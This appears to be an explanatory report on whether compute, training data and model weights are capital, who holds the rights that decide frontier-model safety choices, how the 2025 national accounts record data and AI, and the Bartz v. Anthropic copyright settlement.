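# Whether compute, data and model weights are capital, and who controls safety decisions over them

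## What is owned, what capital means, and which decisions concern safety

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A small number of companies make such models, using computing capacity, known as compute, and large collections of training data. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that determine what the model does. People commonly describe compute, data and weights as capital, but the three often have different owners, and the owner of one can do things that the owner of another cannot. Ownership therefore affects who can decide to train a model, halt the training, let outsiders test the result, release it or withdraw it when there is reason to think it could do serious harm.

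Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta is expected to exceed $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Together with the software company Oracle, they spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, slightly more than the $542.9 billion that their operations brought in, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Some of the money goes to things other than AI. Amazon, for instance, assigns "the majority" of its roughly $220 billion to its cloud computing arm and the rest to its other businesses, as quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

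### How compute and data become model weights

Compute consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the making of a model into design, training and enhancement, followed by deployment. During design, engineers choose the model's structure (such as the number of layers of artificial neurons), the dataset, and how many times the model will go through each item in the dataset. The weights exist at this point, but their values are arbitrary, so the model can't do anything useful.

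Training changes the values. For a language model, a single step runs as follows. The chips pass a stretch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that actually comes next and computes a number for the error, the loss. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the loss smaller, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

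new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The chips repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Engineers then enhance the model by continuing the adjustment on narrower material, or by using people's ratings of its answers to steer it. This usually takes far less compute than the main training run. The developer then stops changing the weights and saves them as a file.

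Running a model requires chips, as training it does. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a single copy of a frontier model might need only a few dozen chips, whereas a popular service needs thousands. They also estimated that most AI compute already went into running models rather than training them. Someone who obtained the weights without paying for the training could therefore use them with modest equipment, but could not serve millions of customers with it.

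Developers spend heavily on chips because performance in training improves smoothly as compute, data and the number of weights grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Sastry and colleagues report that in the years to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the compute a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. At those rates, a leading training run uses sixteen times as much compute after two years and each dollar buys about twice as much, so the bill for chips rises roughly eightfold, an increase few organisations can sustain.

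### What kind of property each asset is

*Property* (Ince, 2015), written for an encyclopedia of political thought, defines property as relations between people that regulate access to things and ideas. Those relations look quite different for a rack of chips than for a file.

A chip is what economists call a rival good, because its capacity is limited and nobody else can use the part that one user's computation occupies. It is also easy to exclude other people from using a chip, since whoever has it in their building can disconnect it from the network or unplug it. A company that wants to train a model must therefore acquire chips or rent time on someone else's. According to Sastry and colleagues, in early 2024 most developers rented, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market outside China.

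Chips are also scarce. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the American company Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at an estimated 80 to 95 per cent, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of leading-edge logic chip production at about 90 per cent. The essay adds that Google rents out the AI chips it designs and does not sell them. That has since changed. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet, Google's parent company, telling investors in its results for the third quarter of 2026 that it was spending on inventory for sales of systems built on those chips. Google can switch off a chip that it rents out through its cloud, because the chip stays on Google's premises, but a sale passes that control to the buyer.

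Data and weights are information, so copying them costs almost nothing, and one person's use of a copy doesn't interfere with another's. To keep others out, the holder has to rely on secrecy, intellectual property law, contracts or the criminal law against theft. None of these works as reliably as locking up a physical object, especially across borders. Sastry and colleagues recall that in the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed.

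Data and weights differ in where the copies start out. Much training data comes from the public internet, so a developer who gathers it cannot keep rivals away from the originals and may not hold the rights to them. The developer can still keep its own work of selecting, cleaning and labelling private. Weights begin as a file on machines the developer uses, and no one else has a copy. Secrecy protects them well until the first theft, leak or publication. After that, the developer has only legal remedies, against people it may be unable to find.

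### Two meanings of capital

Economists use the word capital for a produced asset that people use repeatedly in production for more than a year. A bakery's oven qualifies, but its flour does not, because baking uses it up. Wild land does not qualify either, because nobody produced it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) puts AI systems in the same class as machinery and software, because firms create them through investment and then use them to produce something else. The paper also notes that models differ from ordinary machines: they are expensive to develop but cheap to replicate, one model can serve a great many users at once, and they often improve with further data and use. Serving many users still takes hardware, because each answer briefly occupies some chips, even though the model file can be in many places at once.

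Computing hardware easily meets the economists' definition of capital. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to forty. A company that pays $6 billion for servers and spreads the cost evenly over six years records $1 billion of depreciation a year whether or not the servers are used, so its managers always have a reason to keep them running. Weights do not wear out, but they lose value when better models appear. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a model as an intermediate capital good, which firms use to make further products, and counts economic depreciation among its defining features. Data are harder to classify because much of what developers train on was written by people communicating with one another, with no thought of producing an asset. National statisticians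 have only recently agreed on how to record data.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx used the word differently, to mean value that its owner lays out in order to get more value back. He wrote the sequence as M–C–M′, in which money (M) buys commodities (C), including machines and other people's capacity to work, and the product sells for a larger sum of money (M′). This can happen regularly only if some people own the means of production and others lack them and so have to work for a wage. Marx illustrated this with a story from Edward Gibbon Wakefield, an English writer on colonies, about a Mr Peel who took his means of production to Swan River in West Australia. Owning equipment did not make Peel a capitalist there, because nobody was compelled to work for him. Marx concluded that capital is "not a thing, but a social relation between persons".

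An object can be capital to an economist but not in Marx's sense. For example, a woman may own a sewing machine and use it for years to make clothes for her family. An economist would call the machine capital because it is a produced asset used repeatedly in production. It is not capital in Marx's sense, because she employs nobody, sells nothing and has not put money into it to get more money out. If she moves the same machine to a workshop, hires a seamstress and sells the shirts at a profit, it becomes capital in both senses.

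The same holds for a model. An AI company pays engineers a wage, uses investors' money to buy or rent chips, and sells access to the model hoping for a return, so its weights are capital under either definition. Someone who downloads published weights and runs them at home for private purposes may have capital in the economists' sense but has none in Marx's, even if a company elsewhere is selling access to an identical file.

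Writers who apply Marx to AI do not always keep to his definition. The Substack writer jodi7768, in *AI is Capital*, tells users of Anthropic's model Claude that they are talking to capital, which treats capital as a thing. The same post is closer to Marx where it describes a relation in which everybody's writing went into the training data and a few owners take the proceeds. Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, holds that compute "now functions as fixed capital", which in Marxist usage means equipment that serves through many rounds of production. An economist could agree with that. Timcke's distinctively Marxist claim is that employers depend less on skilled workers, because they can rent a model for skills they once had to hire people for, and that those people gain no ownership of the equipment in exchange. Timcke argues this from the history of machinery and offers no measurements.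 It is well documented that few own the infrastructure, but the essay leaves open how far employers have in fact stopped depending on skilled workers.

### Social property relations

The historian Robert Brenner and the political theorist Ellen Meiksins Wood developed the relational view to explain why people in different societies use their property so differently. Brenner's *Social basis of economic development* (1986) defines property relations as the relations among producers, among those who live off the producers' work, and between the two groups. These relations determine how each group regularly gets access to the means of production and to the product. Wood, in *History or Technological Determinism*, calls them social property relations and argues that every form of society has its own "laws of motion", which arise from the prevailing relations between those who produce and those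 who appropriate what they produce.

Brenner mainly contrasts medieval with modern agriculture. A lord owned land, but the peasants possessed the plots and tools that fed them, and the village community defended their possession. Nobody therefore needed to rent the lord's land or work it for wages. His ownership earned him nothing unless he worked the land himself, and in practice he lived by taking part of the peasants' harvest by force. Under capitalism, producers and the people who organise production have lost this direct access to what they live on. They have to buy it, so they have to sell competitively to stay in business. Later writers call this condition market dependence.

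Two points in Brenner's argument carry over to AI. Legal title to an asset may be of little use to its holder if other people possess the asset in practice and cannot easily be removed. And what an owner can sensibly do with an asset depends on what the owner must do to remain an owner, so the managers of two companies with the same chips and the same fears about a model may act differently if only one company faces competition. Brenner was explaining the growth of farm output and never wrote about machines of this kind. Only evidence about companies with hundreds of billions of dollars behind them can settle whether his reasoning applies to them.

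### Title, possession, income and control

Everyday speech treats ownership as a single thing. The political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, whose book *Assembly* the legal scholar Munzer discusses, describe capitalist property in nearly those terms, as a monopoly of access and decision-making that shuts everyone else out. They also remark that American law students usually learn a different picture, in which property is a bundle of rights. An owner can hand out the rights in a bundle separately. Four of them matter for AI:

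- Legal title is the position of the person or company that the law recognises as owner.
- Possession is physical or technical hold over the thing, such as having the chips in one's building or the file on one's servers.
- The right to income is a claim on what the asset earns.
- Control is the right to decide how people use the asset. Where contract and law are silent, economists speak of a residual control right.

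Four different parties can easily hold the title, possession, income rights and control of a model's weights. A company has title to the file, and the cloud provider that stores it has a degree of possession. Shareholders, and perhaps a business partner with a revenue share, have claims on the income. The board decides on release, unless a contract has given someone else a say.

Buildings and chips can also be owned by one party and used by another. According to Fitzgerald, Meta owns 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the facilities from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. Other investors will own most of the facilities, but Meta will use them and presumably choose what runs in them, within the terms of the leases. *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan,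 counts about $1.3 trillion in future lease commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, but warns that the companies disclose their commitments in different ways.

If Hardt and Negri's description is right, identifying a dangerous model's owner is enough to know who can stop it. On the lawyers' view, the owner may have little power to do so, and one has to trace who holds each right.

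### The decisions that concern safety

A safety decision is a decision to train, pause, test, release, restrict or withdraw a model, made after considering the harm the model could do. Because the definition depends on the reason, delaying a model because its marketing is not ready is an ordinary business decision, while releasing one after weighing a known danger is a safety decision, whether or not the company chose well. Outsiders can see what a company did more easily than why, and companies have an interest in giving the more flattering reason.

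| Decision | What the decider does | What the decider must have |
|---|---|---|
| Start or stop a training run | Commits chips and data to a new model, or halts the work | Use of the chips, through title or a rental contract, and the data |
| Admit outside testers | Lets people from outside the company look for dangerous behaviour | The weights, or a running service built on them |
| Release | Opens the model to customers | The weights, and enough chips to run many copies |
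| Limit uses | Bars some customers or some requests, by contract, filter or further training | Control of the service and its terms |
| Publish the weights | Puts the file where anyone can download it | A single copy of the weights |
| Withdraw | Ends access to a model already in use | Hold over every copy, or over the chips that run them |

Blocking a training run is easier than carrying one out, because a developer needs chips, electricity, data and staff, and anyone who can withhold one of these has something like a veto. Those with this power may include a landlord, a chip supplier, a government with export controls, or a court that rules on the data. Sastry and colleagues discuss creating such a veto deliberately through multiparty control, under which no single party could approve a risky run alone. They say they disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms, if any, would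 be desirable.

Publishing the weights is the one decision in the table that nobody can reverse, because a single downloaded copy is enough to keep the model in use. People who have the file can run it on their own chips, and the developer can no longer limit their uses or withdraw the model. As long as the weights stay private, every other decision can be revised. For example, a company can restart a run that it has stopped, readmit testers, or take back a release.

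Any dispute over a frontier model is then about whether the asset at stake is capital, in which sense, and who made the safety decision or could have made it. Those who could have made it are included because power over a model often goes unused. For example, a data centre owner that has a contractual right to cut off a tenant but leaves the chips running has taken part in the decision, even if nobody in the company ever discussed the model.

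## The 2025 revision of the national accounts: data and models recorded as capital

National accounts are the statistics from which governments calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Statisticians compile them under an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), whose rules determine whether spending counts as investment or as a running cost. Suppose a company has sales of $500 million in a year and also spends $90 million on having its staff compile a dataset that it will use for years. The company's output is $500 million if statisticians treat the $90 million as a running cost, but $590 million if they treat it as investment, because the company is then counted as having produced an asset for itself. Treating the spending as investment therefore makes GDP $90 million higher for the same activity.

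Under the 2008 version of the standard, statisticians treated data that a company made for its own use as a running cost, but could count a database made for sale as investment. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted a new version, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), without a vote on 10 June 2025, and it counts both as investment. National statistical offices are to implement it in 2029 or 2030, according to *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026), a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts.

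### How statisticians classify chips, data and models

Chips were capital under the old rules and still are. The United Nations' *Chapter 11*, the draft text on the capital account, classes computer hardware as equipment within fixed assets, a category that matches the economists' definition of capital. Computers that households buy for their own consumption don't count, so a chip that is capital in a data centre isn't capital in a teenager's gaming computer.

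Statisticians record an asset on the balance sheet of its economic owner, the party entitled to the benefits of using the asset because it has accepted the risks. That party usually holds the legal title too. Under a financial lease, however, the lessor keeps the title while the lessee takes on the risks and rewards, so statisticians record the lessee as having acquired the asset with a loan from the lessor. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a late draft of the new chapter on digitalisation, extends this rule to cloud computing. A customer with a long-term contract for dedicated access to a server is its economic owner if the customer bears the operating risk. A customer who rents capacity as needed has only bought a service. Two developers training models on identical servers could therefore be recorded differently in the national accounts, one as the owner of the servers and the other as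 the buyer of a service.

Data become a fixed asset if their owner will use them in production for more than a year. They have to be digital records of something observable, such as facts or behaviour, that someone has deliberately recorded, organised and stored. Records produced as a by-product of doing business count only if the company keeps or organises them for another purpose. For example, a shop records sales to fulfil orders, and those records become a data asset when the shop stores them to plan its deliveries. Short-lived data, such as the browsing behaviour that advertisers use for targeting, are in principle a running cost.

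The people whom the data describe own no part of this asset. Under the draft chapter on digitalisation, a person who agrees to the collection of their data has not produced anything and so has not supplied a service. If a platform pays for that permission, statisticians group the payment with rents, although rent normally means payment for access to an asset and, under the draft, a right to privacy is not a balance-sheet asset. An earlier version of the United Nations' *Chapter 22* treats videos, images and text that people post online similarly. If nobody pays them, statisticians assume that they made the material for leisure, which is outside production.

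AI models count as computer software. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, an endorsed guidance note from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, defines AI as a computer program operating a system that can recognise, reason, communicate and predict in a way that emulates human beings. The group observes that software already covered such programs, and recommends that statisticians show AI as an "of which" item, a figure reported separately within the software total. A frontier model's weights presumably belong in this item, along with the code that runs them. Chips are excluded because the group limited the definition to software for practical reasons. Comparable figures may take a while because, according to the OECD, there is still no standard definition of investment in AI as a separate asset category.

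A business that pays a developer monthly to use a model buys a service and acquires no asset. If it takes a licence for several years and assumes the risks and rewards of ownership, it may have a fixed asset of its own. The drafters seem to have thought about AI mainly as a program that a company builds or buys. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records a comment that the chapter's section on AI did not mention AI services, and the drafters' proposal to add a few words about them to the part on cloud computing.

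### The cost of a training dataset

Most developers build their models in-house, so statisticians have no sale price to use and value the models by adding up production costs instead. The working group acknowledges that these costs would logically include the training dataset, because a developer who sold the model would set a price high enough to recover the dataset's cost. But the dataset may also be an asset in its own right. If a developer spends $90 million on a dataset and $310 million on everything else, counting the dataset both separately and in the model gives $490 million of investment from $400 million of spending.

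The group therefore recommends leaving the dataset out of the value of an in-house model and recording it only as data. The model in the example is then worth $310 million and the dataset $90 million. The group accepts that this makes in-house models look cheaper than models sold on the market, whose prices may include the cost of the data.

The draft chapter on digitalisation is slightly more permissive. Statisticians should still record training data separately, since the data could have several uses, but they may include in an AI program's value the cost of data that a developer assembled solely to build that program and cannot use again. The earlier version also had a broader sentence that included the cost of data used to develop any intellectual property product in that product's value. The later draft limits this to data used only once. The exception probably matters little for frontier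 developers, who can reuse much of the same text to train successive models.

The drafters also suggest that some AI programs improve with use, which could justify assuming a long service life. This reasoning suits a system that keeps learning while in use, but not a language model whose developer fixes the weights before release.

### How the Bureau of Economic Analysis values data

Santiago Calderón applies the new treatment of data to the United States for the years 1997 to 2024. Few companies sell the data they collect, so he estimates what the data cost to produce, starting with the pay of the people who produce them:

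investment in data = cost factor × sum over all occupations of (employees × average wage × involvement rate)

Employee numbers and wages come from an official survey that covers about 830 occupations. The involvement rate is the share of working time that people in an occupation spend producing data assets. To estimate it, BEA staff select the occupations that plausibly produce such data and set the rate for all others to zero. For the selected occupations, they take a sample of online job advertisements and calculate how many ask for relevant skills, such as digitisation or database management. They round each rate to the nearest 5 per cent, treat anything below 10 per cent as zero, and cap the highest rates at 90 per cent. The rate is 90 per cent for data entry keyers, 60 per cent for database administrators, 40 per cent for data scientists and 10 per cent for software developers.

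BEA already counts research and software as investment, so it must avoid counting the same working hours twice. If an occupation has an involvement rate of 40 per cent, and 20 per cent of its members mainly do research, the rate falls to 40 × (1 − 0.20) = 32 per cent. A similar deduction removes time spent writing software.

The cost factor covers everything other than labour, such as equipment, electricity and purchased services. BEA calculates it by dividing the value of two computing industries' output by what they pay for labour, then averaging the result over ten years. It also scales wages up to full labour costs, including benefits and the earnings of the self-employed.

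BEA calculates this for whole industries, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for one company. If a company employs 500 database administrators at $150,000 a year each, their pay comes to $75 million. At an involvement rate of 60 per cent, $45 million of that is attributed to data. With a cost factor of 2, chosen here as a round number, the company has invested $90 million in data.

BEA then writes the data down by one third of their remaining value each year. It gets this rate by assuming an average service life of five years and dividing 1.65, a figure that it also uses for software, by five. To find the total stock it uses the perpetual inventory method, which adds up past investment and subtracts what has been lost to depreciation. Leaving price changes aside:

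stock this year = ⅔ × stock last year + investment this year

For a single $90 million dataset, depreciation is $30 million in the first year, $20 million in the second and about $13 million in the third. The stock of a company that makes a new $90 million dataset every year grows instead:

| Time | One dataset, in $ million | A new dataset every year, in $ million |
|---|---|---|
| On completion | 90 | 90 |
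| One year later | 60 | 150 |
| Two years later | 40 | 190 |
| Three years later | 26.7 | 216.7 |

The last column approaches $270 million, the point at which a year's depreciation equals a year's investment. BEA has no estimates for the years before 1997, so it uses the same relation to set the opening stock, dividing investment in 1997 by one third. It publishes the stock only from 2002, when about 13 per cent of that opening estimate would be left.

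### What the estimates show

American investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, when the stock of data was worth $1,966 billion. Santiago Calderón also finds that the economy grew by 2.21 per cent a year from 2002 to 2024 when data count as investment, compared with 2.14 per cent in the published accounts. Over 22 years, that difference of 0.07 percentage points raises the ratio of the economy's final size to its starting size by about 1.5 per cent.

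Nearly all of the $875 billion could be unrelated to AI. The industries that invest most in data are professional, scientific and technical services, government, and finance and insurance, and much of the value comes from accountants, clerks and people in business operations. BEA has widened what it counts as output, which does not mean that the production of goods and services such as bread and haircuts grew faster than people had thought.

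The change also affects how economists explain growth. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, which uses the same estimates, finds that including data raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about one third. Economists attribute to productivity any growth they cannot trace to more labour or capital. Counting data as capital accounts for part of that growth, and BEA's *Research Spotlight* reports that measured productivity for the whole economy is slightly lower as a result.

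These figures are all experimental, and BEA has published them for comment before it changes the official accounts. Santiago Calderón lists the asset's boundary, the involvement rates, the prices and the depreciation as still under discussion. The involvement rates look especially unreliable because the formula uses one rate per occupation for the whole period, so a software developer in 1997 counts as spending the same share of the day on data as one in 2024. The single depreciation rate is also crude for training data, since a collection of old books could be useful for decades while a record of this month's prices is soon out of date.

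Valuing data at cost has a larger limitation. When a company scans a novel, statisticians count the cost of scanning and organising it, but not the years the novelist spent writing it. The novel may appear elsewhere in the accounts as a literary original, but as an asset of whoever holds the rights. If a small team cheaply copies a vast amount of text from the internet, statisticians give the resulting dataset a low value, however much revenue a model trained on it might generate. They also value an expensive dataset at its full cost even if it turns out to be useless.

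BEA also excludes data produced for research from its data series, because they already count as research and development. Much of the work at an AI company is research, so a large part of its training data may never appear in the series. This is hard to reconcile with the working group's advice to record training datasets as data. Statistical offices in two countries could both follow the guidance and still classify the same dataset differently. Total investment would be the same in both countries, but their estimates of how much data capital AI developers hold would differ.

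### Company accounts and the life of a chip

The accounts that a company gives its shareholders follow different rules from the national accounts. American rules generally require companies to record research and development as an expense in the year they spend the money. International rules require a company to record development costs as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the product is feasible and likely to earn money. Under both sets of rules, a company records the chips it buys as an asset and spreads their cost over their useful life.

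Suppose that a developer buys chips for $600 million, expects them to last six years, and uses them for a year to train a model. It also spends $300 million on staff, electricity and data, including $90 million for a dataset. Under American accounting rules, its costs for the year would typically be $400 million, including $100 million of depreciation on the chips. Its balance sheet would show chips worth $500 million but would omit the dataset and the model, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. If statisticians wrote the chips down at the same rate, they would record the same $500 million of chips, plus a model worth $310 million and a dataset worth $90 million.

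How long chips remain useful is disputed. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its own from six years to five for part of its equipment, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large technology companies of overstating their profits, arguing that chip makers release new products every two to three years. The companies reply that older chips can move to less demanding work, such as running smaller models. Both sides can be right about the facts, since a chip may work for six years but earn most of its income in the first three. Chips have recently been so scarce that there is demand even for old ones, so the assumption of a long life won't be properly tested until supply catches up.

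The estimate of how long servers last affects the cost of a pause. The company in the earlier example spreads the $6 billion cost of its servers over six years, so it loses $500 million of their value if they stand idle for six months. If they last only three years, it loses $1 billion. Neither figure is a new payment, because the company already paid for the chips, but a manager who expects the shorter life has twice as much to lose by waiting.

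### Income when compute can replace labour

If compute is capital and can do the work that people now do, its owners could end up with most of the income. The economist Pascual Restrepo models this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that compute can eventually perform all economically valuable work, and he distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from accessory work, which it doesn't. As compute becomes more plentiful, firms automate all of the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the accessory work. Growth then depends on the expansion of compute, and wages settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same job.

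A simplified version of his end state shows what happens to the division of income:

output = A × (C + aL)

Here C is the amount of compute, L is the number of hours people work, a is the compute needed to replace one hour of work, and A is what a unit of compute produces. An employer would not pay more than A × a for an hour of labour, because renting compute would be cheaper. Workers' share of income is then aL ÷ (C + aL). If human labour is equivalent to 100 units of compute and there are 100 units of actual compute, workers get half. With 900 units of compute they get 10 per cent, and with 9,900 units they get 1 per cent. In this example, wages stay constant while total income grows, and the growth goes to the owners of compute.

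The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute can take over every kind of work that growth requires. If even one essential task needed people, that task would limit growth, and the people who did it could become very well paid. The model also doesn't specify who owns the chips. Its conclusion would hold whether a handful of companies owned them or every citizen held an equal share, though those two societies would be very different. The simplified equation assumes that the weights are free to use, but a company that had the only good model could charge for it and take part of the income that the equation assigns to compute.

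### Whether copyable knowledge belongs with machines

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) gives a reason to doubt that such equations should treat data like machines. One firm's use of data does not interfere with another's, and the paper works out what this implies for output and income.

If an economy doubles its machines and workers but not its data, it can build a second copy of every factory, use the same data in both, and produce twice as much. If it also doubles its data, and the extra data are at all useful, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns. It conflicts with the usual account of income, in which competition pays each input what an additional unit of it would add to output. Paying machines and workers this way uses up the whole output and leaves nothing for the data. The owner of the data can therefore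 earn an income from them only by restricting access and charging for it.

Jones and Tonetti argue that firms will tend to hoard data even where wider use would benefit the economy, partly because they fear that a competitor would use the data to displace them. In their model, giving consumers property rights in their own data comes close to the best outcome, since consumers can sell the same data to many firms while weighing the loss of privacy.

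The SNA's draft chapter on the capital account treats knowledge as an asset only as long as its use can bring its owner "some form of monopoly profits". It stops being one when it loses its protection or later developments overtake it. But valuing data at cost still makes a country look richer when companies duplicate work needlessly. If two companies separately compile the same $90 million dataset, the country records $180 million of data capital. If one compiles it and gives the other a copy, both are just as well equipped, but the initial investment is only $90 million.

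Software has the same property, and national accountants have treated it as capital for more than two decades. They can reasonably reply that an investment figure records the resources used to make an asset, and that someone did spend $180 million in the first case. The objection is stronger against people who read the stock of data as a measure of what an economy can produce, or who infer from the word "capital" that data and weights must be as scarce as machines.

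### Economic ownership and safety

The classification settles very little about safety decisions. Statisticians record a server or a model on the balance sheet of its economic owner, the party that bears the risks of using it and is entitled to the benefits. These risks are the owner's own, such as chips standing idle or a model finding no customers. They do not include harm the model might do to other people, so becoming a model's economic owner does not give a company a duty to test it or a right to withdraw it.

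The party classified as the owner may not be the one able to act. If a developer leases a data centre for ten years and bears the operating risk, statisticians will treat it as the owner of the servers, although the landlord may hold the keys to the building and have a contractual right to cut off the power. The economic owner of model weights can be hard to identify, because a multinational may hold its intellectual property through subsidiaries in several countries. The draft chapter on the capital account recommends a decision tree for such cases. Whichever subsidiary the statisticians choose, an executive in another country may control the decision to release the model.

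## Books used for training: the authors' case against Anthropic

Statisticians don't count the cost of writing a novel as part of the cost of a training dataset, but the novelist can sue a developer for copying the book. In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books into such a dataset without permission or payment. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ended in July 2026, when a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement. The court documents describe in unusual detail how a frontier developer acquires data and what the writers can demand in return.

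### What Anthropic copied

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three downloads from pirate libraries, which offer books online without the copyright owners' permission. Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, downloaded a collection of 196,640 books called Books3 in early 2021, and at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen) that June. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Some were duplicates, and Anthropic ended up with five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. The company knew the books were pirated. It could have bought them, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

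For legal reasons, Anthropic later became reluctant to train on pirated books, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, for many millions of dollars. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

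Anthropic put the pirated and scanned files into a central library, from which its engineers chose books for training. They copied each book, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text into sequences of numbers. The authors argued that the finished weights contained compressed copies of the books, and Alsup assumed for his ruling that they did. Anthropic prized books like the authors' for their good writing. It could have managed without them, but would have had to spend more on things such as staff writers and electricity for extra training.

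### The 2025 ruling

American law allows people to copy a work without permission if the copying is a "fair use", which judges decide by weighing four factors. Alsup applied them separately to three sets of copies:

| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of bought books | Pirated copies kept in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
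| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Favours the authors |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Effect on the work's market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours the authors |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared training to a person learning to write by reading, and considered it unthinkable to charge readers each time they draw on a book they remember. The authors did not claim that Anthropic's model, Claude, had given users copies of their books, and he said the case would be different if they had. They did argue that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed it would, but replied that teaching schoolchildren to write has the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. He also assumed that a market in training licences could develop,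 but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the income from it.

Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. That reasoning did not apply to the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so Alsup treated building a permanent library as a separate use from training and ordered a trial on damages.

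Under this ruling, a developer who lawfully acquires a copy of a book may train on it whether or not the author agrees. Refusing a licence achieves little, because the author can't stop a reader from selling a second-hand copy to the developer. The authors owned their copyrights, but the rights that came with ownership did not include control over training.

### The settlement

Damages for copyright infringement in the United States can range from $200 to $150,000 per work. The authors' class action eventually covered 482,460 works, so the total would have been about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work and more than $72 billion at the maximum. The maximum was many times Claude's annual revenue, which Alsup put at over $1 billion. The authors could have lost at trial or on appeal and received nothing. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025.

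Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs. She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. After fees, expenses and a reserve for administration, about $1.38 billion remains, or roughly $2,850 for each listed work. Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April 2026, so the payment for a claimed work could be nearer $3,100. Authors often have to share the payment with their publishers.

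Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. The first payments to owners, about 70 per cent of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

The class covers only books from LibGen and PiLiMi that had a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. An author who had never registered a book gets nothing from the fund but keeps the right to sue. Class members gave up their claims over past copying for training. They can still sue over anything the models produce, and over Anthropic's conduct on or after 25 August 2025.

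Anthropic is paying for having taken and kept the books, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. Some news reports misleadingly described the money as payment for training. Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. Alsup had found that the company trained models on parts of both collections, but both statements can be true if it never released those models commercially.

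### Rulings since then

Two days after Alsup's order, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about books. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports his warning that authors with better evidence could win by showing "market dilution", meaning that AI output had crowded out their books. Alsup had compared this argument to a complaint about schools.

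On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a search engine for lawyers on about 25,000 memoranda based on headnotes, the summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw. The court found that ROSS used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw, to compete with it. ROSS could have trained on the freely available court opinions, but the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

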